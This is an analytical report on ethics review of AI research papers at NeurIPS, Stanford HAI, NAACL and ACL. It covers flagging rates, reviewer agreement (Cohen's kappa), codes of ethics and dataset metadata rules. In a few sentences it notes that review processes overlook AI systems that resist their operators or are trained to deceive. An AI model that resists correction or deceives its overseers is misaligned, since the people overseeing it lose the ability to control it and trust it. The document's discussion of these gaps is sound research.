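| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 43 |

Some papers appear in more than one row. The organisers had prepared mainly for fairness problems. They had 92 fairness experts for 34 papers, but only 13 people with legal expertise for 28 papers. The form included plagiarism by mistake. Plagiarism breaks the code of conduct and is a matter for the program chairs.

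None of the seven areas specifically covers accidents or loss of control over an AI system. A reviewer worried about either would probably have chosen "inappropriate applications and impact", but the form's example for that area was human rights. Bengio and colleagues also listed the problems that ethics reviewers met most often, including generators of fake text, faces and voices, face recognition, datasets withdrawn by their creators, attacks on public systems whose owners had not been warned, missing consent, and exploited crowd workers. Nothing on the list is about a system that fails dangerously or resists its operators.

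The ethics reviewers of 2021 dealt mostly with data, privacy, bias and misuse. Nobody published a count of flags about accidents or loss of control, but there were probably very few. The guidelines would have allowed such flags under "safety concerns", and the organisers knew the subject, because the 2020 call had listed AI safety among its topics. Reviewers may have seen little reason to worry about controlling the systems of 2021.

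### How well reviewers agreed on what to flag

Bengio and colleagues considered the choice of papers the biggest weakness of the process. Only eight of the flagged papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. The other 97% went to the ethics reviewers because one person had flagged them.

In the duplicate-review experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common.

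| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 843 papers, or 95.6%, including 840 that neither flagged and three that both flagged. If they had picked their 23 and 22 papers at random, they would still have agreed on about 95.0%, and would have had 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6, flagged papers in common on average.

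Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce, and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the flags,

κ = (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503) = 0.0055 ÷ 0.0497 ≈ 0.11

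For comparison, the same committees' decisions to accept or reject papers had a kappa of about 0.34. Flagging was therefore considerably less consistent than acceptance, which is itself known to be inconsistent.

The two committees' flags overlapped more than chance would predict. If both had flagged papers at random, there would have been only about a 2% chance of their flagging three or more of the same papers. A paper flagged by one committee had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other, compared with about 2% for one the first committee had not flagged. But the committees had so few flagged papers in common that one more would have raised kappa to 0.16 and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.07.

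The ethics reviewers agreed much better than the committees. In 61% of the 202 papers with two ethics reviews, at least one of the pair found no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other disagreed. That works out at about 52 papers on which they split, 71 that both thought free of issues and 79 that both thought had one. They agreed on 150 of 202, or 74%. Each reviewer found no issue about 48% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 50% of papers, and

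κ = (0.743 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.48

The two kappas come from different tasks. Ethics reviewers answered a direct question about a paper that someone had already flagged, whereas technical reviewers had to notice a problem unprompted, in a paper that most likely had none, while checking the proofs and experiments. The ethics reviewers also joined the same discussion of each paper, so they may have influenced each other. Still, more of the inconsistency probably came from how technical reviewers chose the papers than from how ethics reviewers assessed them.

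The ethics reviewers had more trouble deciding whether authors had dealt with a problem. In 82% of the papers with two reviews, at least one reviewer marked that the authors had not acknowledged the issue, and in 43% of those cases the other thought they had. These figures are puzzling because both reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the papers. At least 17% of the papers must therefore have had two reviewers who saw no issue, at least one of whom also marked that the authors hadn't acknowledged it. Perhaps some reviewers used that box for any paper that didn't discuss societal impact. Bengio and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on both questions.

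### False alarms and missed papers

The 71 papers that both ethics reviewers cleared make up about 35% of those with two reviews. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them, for instance because of poorly presented results. Others had flagged plagiarism, as the form invited them to.

Nobody knows how many papers should have been flagged but weren't. Late in the review process, the program chairs searched all the submissions for keywords. They looked for datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, and for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. They found unflagged papers in both groups.

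The chairs recommended that their successors run a keyword search early and send the results straight to ethics review. A keyword search has the advantage of treating every paper alike, but it works best for problems that have a name. For example, a search for "Tiny Images" will find nearly every paper that uses the dataset openly. The conference would still depend on reviewers' judgement to catch harms that the organisers hadn't thought of.

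### Did a flag hurt a paper's chances?

The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all submissions, but this difference doesn't show that being flagged reduced a paper's chance of acceptance.

The conference accepted about 42 of the flagged papers. At the overall acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 68. Rejection on ethical grounds explains only one of the 26 fewer acceptances. Poor quality probably explains many of the others, because reviewers sometimes flagged papers they disliked, and papers flagged for plagiarism should be rejected in any case.

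Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. Authors often withdraw after poor reviews, so this too may reflect quality. Without the withdrawn papers, the acceptance rates still differ, at about 23% for flagged papers and 32% overall. The published overall rate includes papers that left the process before anyone reviewed them, so Bengio and colleagues thought the true difference was larger than the published one. Excluding those papers barely changes the rate, though. NeurIPS gave a rate of 25.8% for papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out and were not part of the duplicate experiment.

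A flag could still have done some harm. An area chair may have counted an ethical concern against a borderline paper without saying so, and some authors may have withdrawn because of the flag. The duplicated papers would allow a better test, since 39 of them had a flag from only one committee and one could compare how the two committees treated each paper. The result would not be conclusive, because there are few such papers and the committee that flagged a paper may already have disliked it.

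### What authors wrote once the section was optional

Liu and colleagues studied the accepted papers of 2021 to see how authors discussed harm when they no longer had to write a separate section. Their software searched the papers and appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and extracted the text that followed. It found a discussion in 768 of 2,334 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of accepted papers had included a genuine statement.

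Some of the fall could be an artefact, because authors can discuss harm without using any of the phrases the software searched for. Liu and colleagues checked 12 random papers from the 1,566 that their software had passed over and found no discussion of societal impact in any. A sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%, which would raise the share of papers with a discussion to 48%. Even then, roughly half of authors stopped writing about societal impact when the conference stopped requiring a section on it.

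The team then read a random sample of 231 statements. In 33 (14%), authors described malicious users, who might make fake videos or spy on people. In 41 (18%), they warned about uses outside the conditions the method was designed for. NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative effects, but 84 statements (36%) discussed positive ones, usually alongside the negative. In 18 (7.8%), authors wrote that theoretical work had no societal impact.

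Authors occasionally raised long-term dangers. One group mentioned biochemical weapons. Another discussed misalignment between people and AI, and suggested using human preference data to adjust trained systems before deployment. Liu and colleagues reported these as examples and did not count how many authors shared such concerns.

Authors suggested a remedy in 26 statements (11%) and carried one out in only five (2.2%). One such remedy was a faster algorithm to reduce the energy used in training. More often, authors left the problem to others. Some told practitioners to take "care" without explaining how, some argued that their method shared the faults of its subfield, and some deferred the question to future work.

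Liu and colleagues suspected that this habit could do harm, because authors who write every year that the consequences are out of their hands may come to believe it. That is possible, but the statements can't show it, and some of these authors were right. A mathematician who improves a general clustering method has very little control over how people use it. Someone who releases a working face generator has a much weaker excuse, because they could restrict access to it.

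### What the ethics reviewers asked for

NeurIPS published the ethics reviews of all accepted papers, and of rejected papers whose authors agreed. Liu and colleagues read all 96 of these reviews, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample leans heavily towards papers whose problems were mild or fixable.

In 21 reviews (21.9%), the ethics reviewer raised a matter of policy, such as missing documents about approval for experiments on people or animals. In 67 (69.8%), the reviewer raised an issue that required more judgement. Typical concerns were bias, privacy, dubious datasets and the environmental impact of large models. One paper was about converting one voice into another, much like the hypothetical voice copier at the start of this report. An ethics reviewer feared that white supremacists could use the technology to harass people.

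Most of the advice was about wording. Ethics reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in 64 reviews (66.7%) and removing material in only six (6.3%). In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked them to take steps to reduce the harm. One reviewer told the authors that they didn't have to "fix" the concerns, only to explain how these affected the value of their model.

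Reviewers asked for material to be removed in only a few cases. One asked a team to drop experiments on predicting whether a face was attractive. Another asked a team to stop using Tiny Images, a dataset that had been withdrawn. The team agreed to replace it and explained that they had chosen it only because an earlier ICLR paper had used it. A withdrawn dataset can stay in use this way even if nobody defends it.

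In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer pointed out that the problem was common to a whole field. Some used this as a reason for leniency. One argued that anybody could misuse the image generators, so the concern was no reason to reject this paper. This leniency is fair to the authors, who would otherwise be penalized for a problem they share with hundreds of colleagues. But reviewing papers one at a time can miss the way a field becomes steadily more dangerous through papers that each add very little.

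The ethics reviewers generally addressed the concern that had led to the flag. Liu and colleagues found at least some match in 86 of the 96 reviews (89.6%), though they counted generously, automatically recording a match where the technical reviewer had given no reason for the flag. The figure is compatible with the low kappa for flagging because it measures whether the ethics reviewer took up the stated concern, not whether a second committee would have raised it.

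Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews (58%). When the reviewer had made suggestions, these authors were always willing to adopt at least some of them. The organisers counted 452 ethics reviews in total, public and private, and authors replied to 31% of them. Authors whose papers were heading for rejection probably saw less reason to reply, which is a problem because the process was meant to educate everyone.

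Agreeing to make changes also committed authors to little. Many promised changes while defending the work, for instance by listing its benefits (15 replies) or correcting something the ethics reviewer had written (11 replies). The conference verified the changes before publication only for the eight papers it had accepted conditionally.

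## NeurIPS since 2022: a code of ethics and advisory review

In 2021 NeurIPS had guidelines for its ethics reviewers, but no code for anyone else involved. It released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and formally published it in 2023. The code covers authors, reviewers and organisers.

### The Code of Ethics

The first part covers harm researchers do during a project. They must pay crowd workers at least the local minimum hourly wage. They must also follow their institution's procedures for research on people, such as getting approval from an institutional review board. If there are none, they can arrange an informal review, such as one by colleagues. When they collect data about real people, they should ask for consent or explain why they could not.

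The second part covers the finished work's effects on society. It has eight headings: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. The third part proposes ways to reduce harm, such as documenting a dataset's limits, licensing a model for particular uses and encrypting sensitive data.

NeurIPS prohibits few kinds of research outright. It does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". It also tells authors not to use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as race. In the rest of the code's second part, it mostly asks authors to consider or disclose potential harms.

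Even the two grounds for refusal are hard to apply. A team that builds a better system for tracking moving vehicles can honestly describe its primary goal as computer vision, regardless of how an army later uses the system. Laws also differ between countries. NeurIPS makes some allowance for bad laws. Authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations may submit their work if they supply additional information.

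Under the safety clause, authors should consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people, through direct use, side effects or misuse. Under the security clause, they should consider whether it could create vulnerabilities or "cause serious accidents when deployed in real world environments". The security clause is a little more demanding, because authors who find such a risk should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection, though a recommendation need only be a sentence or two long.

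In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to release models that have a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before they get access. The code does not mention keeping such a model private. The next clause asks authors to give outsiders what they need to examine a model, including its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision, so the two clauses can conflict, and the code has no rule for a model that is both dangerous and worth auditing.

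The code doesn't mention loss of human control over AI. Authors worried about a system that resists correction could discuss it as a "side effect" or a "serious accident", and the code's reading list includes an overview of AI safety, but nothing in the text itself would prompt authors to consider this risk. The code also offers no specific advice to a safety researcher who has trained a model to be deceptive in order to study deception and must decide whether to release it.

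The code has had some influence beyond NeurIPS. ICML refers its reviewers to it for a fuller discussion of ethical concerns.

### How many papers reviewers flagged

Reviewers flagged 2.9% of main-track papers in 2021. The totals for later years also include the smaller track for datasets and benchmarks.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | 128 (main track) |
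| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | 377 |

The number of flagged papers nearly doubled in 2024, while submissions grew by 31%. The conference also had slightly fewer ethics reviewers than in 2023, so flagged papers per ethics reviewer rose from 1.3 to 2.5.

The cause of the increase is unclear because NeurIPS (2024) did not divide the 958 papers by track. If reviewers in the main track had flagged papers at the same rate as in 2023, the other 457 would have come from the dataset track. That would be 25% of the dataset track's submissions, the same rate as in 2022. So reviewers might have become more concerned about papers in general, or the dataset track might have returned to its old rate.

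NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count for 2025 or 2026. The 2025 program chairs' account of that year's process does not cover ethics review, and neither does *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

#### Two counts for 2022

The number of papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS 2022 is uncertain. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the dataset track, or 500 in total. The 2023 ethics chairs, writing for NeurIPS, gave 362 and 112, or 474 in total, and did not explain the difference. Papers moving between tracks can't fully account for it, because the main-track figure fell by 57 and the dataset figure rose by only 31.

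The share of papers flagged fell from 2022 to 2023 on both counts, although the number flagged rose by 28 on the later count and by two on the earlier one.

Many of the 2022 flags were false alarms. Of the 419 flagged main-track papers, 115 had a flag with no specific area of concern. The ethics chairs checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of all flagged main-track papers. The share of false alarms may well be higher, since some reviewers who did name a concern were presumably mistaken. Luccioni and her fellow chairs also heard from ethics reviewers who struggled to tell what the concern was, because the form gave technical reviewers no space to explain a flag.

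#### What the concerns were

In 2023 NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern for every paper they flagged. The table shows how many papers were flagged for each area, also as a percentage of the 362 papers flagged in 2022 (on the later count) and the 395 flagged in 2023. One paper can appear in several rows.

| Area of concern, main track | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
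| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 47 (13%) | 122 (31%) |
| Privacy and security | 63 (17%) | 91 (23%) |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 35 (10%) | 83 (21%) |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 (13%) | 76 (19%) |
| Research integrity | 56 (15%) | 63 (16%) |
| Responsible research practice | 30 (8%) | 61 (15%) |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | not an option | 53 (13%) |
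| Legal compliance | 17 (5%) | 39 (10%) |
| "I don't know" | 38 (10%) | not an option |
| No area named | 80 (22%) | not an option |

The official percentages for 2023 are too high because NeurIPS divided that year's counts by the 2022 total. For example, it reported 33.7% for bias and fairness, but the correct figure is 31% (122 of 395).

NeurIPS also reported that reviewers flagged fairness concerns at "nearly triple the rate" of the previous year. Part of this rise probably comes from the new requirement. In 2022, between 80 and 118 of the flagged papers had no specific concern attached, depending on whether the reviewers who ticked "I don't know" also ticked something else. Among the papers that did have one, reviewers flagged fairness in 17% to 19%. The rise to 31% is still large, but well short of triple. A growing number of papers on language models might explain some of it, though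 there is no way to confirm this from the published figures.

These areas are almost the same as in 2021, so the counts can't show how often reviewers worried about accidents or loss of control. The 2026 form has a box for "safety and security", which would give a rough idea of this if NeurIPS published the results.

### Why dataset papers attract more flags

By the later count, reviewers flagged 25.06% of dataset papers in 2022, compared with 3.48% of papers in the main track. In 2023 the rates were 10.96% and 3.20%.

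The main reason is probably that a paper on a new algorithm can use data that somebody else collected, whereas researchers who create a new dataset have to answer for how they collected it. They may have copied photographs from the web, recorded people's faces or voices, or gathered medical records. Luccioni and colleagues list consent, privacy, anonymity, biometrics, storage and web scraping among the problems. The ethics reviewers often asked for better documentation, and questions about institutional review boards arose repeatedly. NeurIPS decided not to require approval from such a board, because researchers in some countries have much less access to one.

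Reviewers might also just be quicker to suspect a dataset. The 2022 results suggest some of this, because 50 of the 81 flagged dataset papers turned out to have no apparent ethical issue. But the other 31 had confirmed problems, and they make up 6.9% of the 447 dataset submissions. In the main track, at most 316 flagged papers could have had a real problem, or 3.0% of submissions. So dataset papers had confirmed problems at more than twice the highest rate possible for flagged main-track papers. (Neither figure includes problems that reviewers missed.)

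The ethics chairs rated two of the 31 confirmed problems as minor and 25 as serious. They considered the remaining four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the track chairs.

The 2023 ethics chairs were "heartened" that reviewers had flagged fewer dataset papers even though submissions had more than doubled, and saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be too optimistic. The chairs counted 107 flagged papers in 2023, down from 112 in 2022, but an earlier count for 2022 found only 81. The share of submissions flagged fell sharply to 11%, from 25% on the chairs' count or 18% on the earlier one. Authors may have become more careful, or the new submissions may have included more tests of reasoning or programming, which involve little personal data.

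### The rules in 2026

Ethics reviewers still only advise. NeurIPS calls the program committee (the reviewers, area chairs and program chairs) the "sole decision-making process" for papers. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but NeurIPS expects this to be rare. In past cases, authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS had been able to reject papers on ethical grounds since 2020, but in 2022 technical reviewers were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a sound paper.

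NeurIPS describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, but it sets a high threshold for requesting it. The 2026 handbook tells reviewers to flag a paper only for concerns that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated", so an author whose paper is flagged has good reason to worry. In 2021, by contrast, the organisers wanted as many authors as possible to get advice.

Technical reviewers handle clear cases themselves, without an ethics review. One example in the handbook is a paper that fails to discuss dual use, the possibility that people could use its method for harm as well as good. The reviewer can ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to try another conference. Counts of flagged papers therefore leave out some of the papers that NeurIPS rejects partly over harm, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

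The dataset track has a similar rule. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in that track to flag a paper only if it raises an ethical issue and they aren't confident enough to judge the issue or suggest a remedy. For instance, a reviewer should ask for an ethics review if a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards seems to lack proper access controls and the reviewer doesn't know the usual practice. A paper that exposes discrimination in a model's output and proposes a way to measure or reduce it needs no ethics review, provided it raises no ethical concern of its own. The second example is useful for researchers who study harm because it shows reviewers that an unpleasant subject is not a reason to flag a paper.

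The paper checklist is still compulsory, and a separate section on broader impacts is still optional. The checklist doesn't count towards the page limit, but any discussion of negative effects in the paper does. Reviewers know that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason for rejection, so authors risk less by answering honestly. In 2024 NeurIPS also tested a language model that checked authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024).

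NeurIPS keeps ethics flags confidential, and an accepted paper's authors decide whether to publish its ethics review. This protects authors from online attacks over concerns that may prove baseless, but it makes the process harder to study than in 2021, when Liu and colleagues could read the ethics reviews of every accepted paper.

The handbook also allows heavy penalties. NeurIPS may investigate a breach of the code at any time, even after publication, and may withdraw the paper's published status, inform the authors' employers or bar the authors from future conferences. Some of this wording refers to the "colluding parties", so it seems to come from the rules on reviewers who trade favours. The 2022 ethics chairs had argued for educating authors instead of trying "to impose penalties" on them, so the written policy, at least, has changed direction.

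### New metadata for datasets

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the dataset track "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope to the study of evaluation itself. Authors submitting datasets already had to supply a Croissant file, which describes a dataset in a standard machine-readable format. The file must now also contain what the organisers call Responsible AI metadata, such as the dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended use. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) hope that this will reduce misuse and misleading results.

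Authors can fill in the fields with an online form, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, where they enter the tasks the dataset was not designed for and the conditions under which they expect it to fail. For example, a team that had recorded adults reading aloud in quiet rooms would have to write that the data are unsuitable for testing how well software understands children, or anyone on a busy street. Other researchers could then learn this before using the dataset, without searching the paper for it.

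Software then checks the file and posts a report for the reviewers. Reviewers can let authors correct a small gap during the review, but must refer serious omissions to the area chair. NeurIPS may reject a paper without further review if fields in the file are empty or contain placeholder text. This is much stricter than in 2020, when "not applicable" was often an acceptable broader impact statement.

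The software can check whether a field is filled in but not whether its contents are true, so NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge whether authors have adequately documented biases and sensitive information. Reviewers may find this difficult because often only the people who collected a dataset can see its worst faults. The new fields will probably most help authors who were willing to describe their data's limits but did not know what to include.

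### Is review at publication too late?

By the time NeurIPS receives a paper, its authors have finished the work. If they collected people's data without consent, the harm has already happened. If they built a tool for fraud, NeurIPS can reject the paper, but people will still know how the tool works. NeurIPS also lets authors post a paper online before submitting it, in which case a rejection may make little difference to who reads it.

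Late review can still affect what authors release with a paper, such as a model's weights or a dataset of faces. Rules that authors know in advance may also influence earlier choices. A student who knows that NeurIPS bars withdrawn datasets can avoid them from the start, and a team that needs approval for experiments on people has to get it before starting. Late reviewers can also judge a finished method instead of guessing what a proposal will lead to.

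But these arguments only show that late review is better than none. Advice about which data to collect, whom to consult or whether to build something at all is much more useful at the start of a project, when it is easy to act on. A conference isn't well placed to give that advice, because it has no contact with most projects until the work is finished.

### Stanford's review before funding

A funder can intervene earlier, because researchers need its money before they start. Stanford began doing this in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before they receive grant money from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

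The Stanford panel considers a project's effects on people other than its volunteers, a role that institutional review boards don't fill. A board might approve a project on predicting crime because the volunteers are safe, without asking what the police would do with the results.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which applicants for funding submit an ethics statement with their proposal, setting out the risks to society and how they plan to reduce them. NeurIPS authors did much the same in 2020, but funding applicants can still change the project. The funding programme first assesses the proposal's scientific merit. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines then reads the statement and exchanges comments with the applicants until it is ready to make a recommendation to the funder. Stanford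 HAI said in 2021 that the aim was to reduce risks early in the research.

The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the process, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. The researchers also wanted more help thinking through ethical questions. NeurIPS authors had said something similar about their broader impact statements in 2020.

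The 58% is encouraging because these researchers reported changes to the research itself, while NeurIPS's ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to add text to finished papers. However, the figure rests on the researchers' own impressions, and they had some reason to speak well of a process that controlled their funding. "Influenced" could mean that a team dropped a dangerous application or that it added one more person to an advisory group. The survey also had no comparison group of similar projects without a review, and it could not show whether the funded projects went on to do less harm.

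In Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), scholars involved in the review drew on five years of experience with the model to advise the National Science Foundation, a large American research funder. The response also discusses the administrative difficulties of setting up such a process.

It would be hard to extend this to all of machine learning. A panel of professors can discuss 41 proposals at length, but NeurIPS received more than 500 times as many papers in 2025. Company researchers, who build many of the most capable models, don't usually apply for grants, so a university funder can't require them to go through review. Their employers could run a similar review. Luccioni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Microsoft and DeepMind had launched internal reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. But a company has an interest in approving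 its own projects, and outsiders can rarely see how it decides. A conference may be the first place where someone outside the company can object to its research.

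## NAACL 2021: an ethics committee for language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, began reviewing papers for harm at about the same time as NeurIPS. They often have a more direct reason to do so, because they study text that people wrote, such as social media posts, and pay crowd workers to label it. Many of their systems, such as translation and search tools, are also close to being products. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) traces most of the field's ethical issues to the data researchers use.

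Institutional review boards cover only part of the ethics of language research. Bender (2024), in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, pointed out that the people a language system affects often don't count as "human subjects", that some of the research happens outside federally funded universities, and that researchers at those universities often skip the review.

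One of Bender's examples is GermEval 2020, a contest whose organisers asked teams to predict people's intellectual ability and personality from their writing. After protests, the organisers renamed the task and added a panel discussion, but did not withdraw it. Another example is a 2019 paper on predicting prison terms from Chinese court records. Its authors meant the predictions as a check on judgments under review, but critics argued that perhaps nobody should use algorithms for such decisions. Two other researchers replied that academic freedom also matters and that, because values differ around the world, the field should default to the most permissive position.

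That default would leave an ethics committee with very little to do. Bender answers the charge of censorship by saying that conferences already judge academic quality, and that ethical practice and scientific validity "are almost never at odds". The prison paper seems to show how they could conflict, since a predictor may be accurate and still be a bad thing to build.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the ACM's Code of Ethics in March 2020. EMNLP tried ethics review later that year, but brought in its ethics chairs only after technical reviewing was over. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists 15 papers that received ethics review there, of which eight were conditionally accepted and six were rejected on ethical grounds.

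### How the committee worked

NAACL is the conference of the association's North American chapter. In September 2020, Emily Bender and Karën Fort began planning the ethics review for its 2021 meeting, and they recruited a much larger committee. The program chairs gave its size as 36, while Bender and Fort counted 38 reviewers plus themselves, from 22 countries. No member reviewed a paper from the country where they worked, which gave reviewers some protection if their criticism was unwelcome at home.

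A month before the deadline, the ethics chairs published a guide for authors. Authors could add an "ethical considerations" section that did not count towards the page limit. But NAACL told reviewers that papers on sensitive data or tasks "will not be accepted" if they did not discuss the ethical issues.

Technical reviewers also had a list of questions that varied with the kind of paper. For a new dataset, they checked how the authors had decided that annotators' pay was fair. For an application, they considered the harm it might do when it worked correctly, when it gave wrong results and when somebody misused it. With software that detects depression from social media posts, for example, a correct result might reach an employer, a wrong one might label a healthy person as ill, and a scammer could use either to find vulnerable people. None of the questions concerned losing control of an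 AI system, though one was about limits on systems that keep learning from their users.

Reviewers flagged 156 papers, including 143 of the 1,797 in the main track. Bender and Fort removed those flagged for no apparent reason, often with no written justification, and sent each of the remaining 113 to two ethics reviewers. Many of these were likely to be rejected, but the chairs wanted their authors to get the advice too.

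The ethics reviewers commented on the research, on how the authors described it and on how to improve it. They also confidentially recommended accepting the paper as it was, accepting it conditionally or rejecting it. Of the 30 papers still in contention after technical review, Bender and Fort then recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four.

### The conditions and the decisions

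The chairs of each track made the final decisions. In the main track, the program chairs conditionally accepted seven papers, eventually accepting six and rejecting one.

Most of the conditions concerned how the research was done. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, authors typically had to clarify their procedures for research on people, their approval from a review board, or whether they had followed the terms of service of the websites they took data from. Other conditions concerned the technology's possible consequences. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, a set of slides by Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), includes a sample letter requesting a fuller discussion of how the technology might fail, whom that would harm, whether marginalised people were more likely to suffer, and which malicious uses regulators should know about.

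It is unclear how closely the program chairs followed the committee's advice. They counted 13 recommendations for conditional acceptance and four for rejection, probably leaving out the two smaller tracks. Only seven of those 17 papers received a conditional acceptance. Some of the others failed on technical grounds, but neither the chairs nor the committee published a full breakdown. If the chairs rejected all four papers on ethical grounds, as recommended, the review blocked five papers instead of one.

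### Compared with NeurIPS 2021

| Main track | NAACL 2021 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,797 | 9,122 |
| Flagged | 143 (8.0%) | 265 (2.9%) |
| Conditionally accepted at first | 7 | 8 |
| Known to be blocked | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked, as share of flagged | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Each conference blocked one paper, so the difference between 0.7% and 0.4% could easily be due to chance. If NAACL actually blocked five, its share would be 3.5%, which would be hard to explain by chance.

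The flagging rules also distort the comparison. A single reviewer could flag a paper at either conference, but NAACL gave its reviewers a long list of questions and treated a missing discussion as a serious fault. Its reviewers therefore probably flagged many mild cases, which make the share of flagged papers that were blocked look smaller. NAACL may have been stricter than the table suggests.

Counting only papers that were otherwise good enough to accept removes part of this problem. NAACL blocked at least one of about 30 such papers and NeurIPS one of about 43, which again is too few to tell whether the two rates differ. The 30 papers were 27% of those the ethics committee reviewed, and NAACL's *Paper Review Process* reports an overall acceptance rate of 26%. The flagged papers at NAACL therefore seem to have been about as good technically as the rest, which was not true at NeurIPS.

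### Where the chairs disagreed

The program chairs called ethics review "highly valuable" but thought a conference was the wrong place for it. A review board may spend months exchanging questions and corrections with researchers before a study begins. The NAACL committee had a few weeks to review finished studies, and the authors had little chance to explain themselves. Sometimes the committee objected to a study that the authors' own review board had approved. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues recalled that in disputes over terms of service, the committee would cite one clause and the authors another.

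They wanted review boards at authors' institutions to oversee research on people, and the institutions' legal departments to handle terms of service. They thought the conference should accept an institution's approval as sufficient. For authors without a board or a lawyer, they suggested that the ACL might set up its own standing review board.

Bender and Fort agreed that authors should think about ethics at the start, and that no added section can repair data collected in violation of people's privacy. But they saw their work more as a way to improve the field's habits than as a test of compliance. In a discussion with the program chairs, they argued that a board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while ethics review decides whether a conference should publish it. The chairs replied that these were essentially the same question.

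The program chairs have the better argument on pay, consent and contracts, where early advice is more useful and a volunteer committee has no special expertise. Their proposal is weaker when it comes to effects on society, which review boards mostly leave out. The chairs admitted that boards sometimes miss the implications of AI research, and hoped that researchers would educate them. *‘Just What do You Think You’re Doing, Dave?’* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021) reports "many disagreements" after this first round.

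### What became permanent

The ACL's main conference that summer largely copied the NAACL process, including most of its questions. According to the ethics chairs' account in ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), about 247 papers were referred, of which 50 were referred by mistake and some 115 raised only common problems. The chairs saved time by writing standard text for problems such as dual use and crowd workers' pay. They set conditions for 28 papers and rejected none. Like the NAACL program chairs, they considered copyright outside their expertise. They also wanted area chairs to keep rejecting papers over ethical problems without waiting for the committee.

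In October 2021 the ACL set up a permanent Ethics Committee to keep its conferences consistent. The NAACL 2022 program chairs then helped write a Responsible NLP Research checklist, which drew largely on the NeurIPS checklist and two earlier ones for language research. It became part of ACL Rolling Review, a shared system in which authors have a paper reviewed and then commit it to a conference.

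Every author must answer, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ACL Rolling Review accepts a "no" if the authors justify it, but may reject a paper without review if they systematically leave out justifications. It also tells authors that approval from a review board does not excuse them from discussing societal impact, a point on which it agrees with Bender and Fort.

The 2026 rules of ACL Rolling Review combine these measures:

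- The checklist is compulsory, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Since EMNLP 2025, the checklists of accepted papers have been public.
- An ethical considerations section is optional and doesn't count towards the page limit.
- A section on the work's limitations is compulsory. Papers without one are rejected without review.
- Flagged papers go to an ethics committee, and the organisers may reject papers on ethical grounds.

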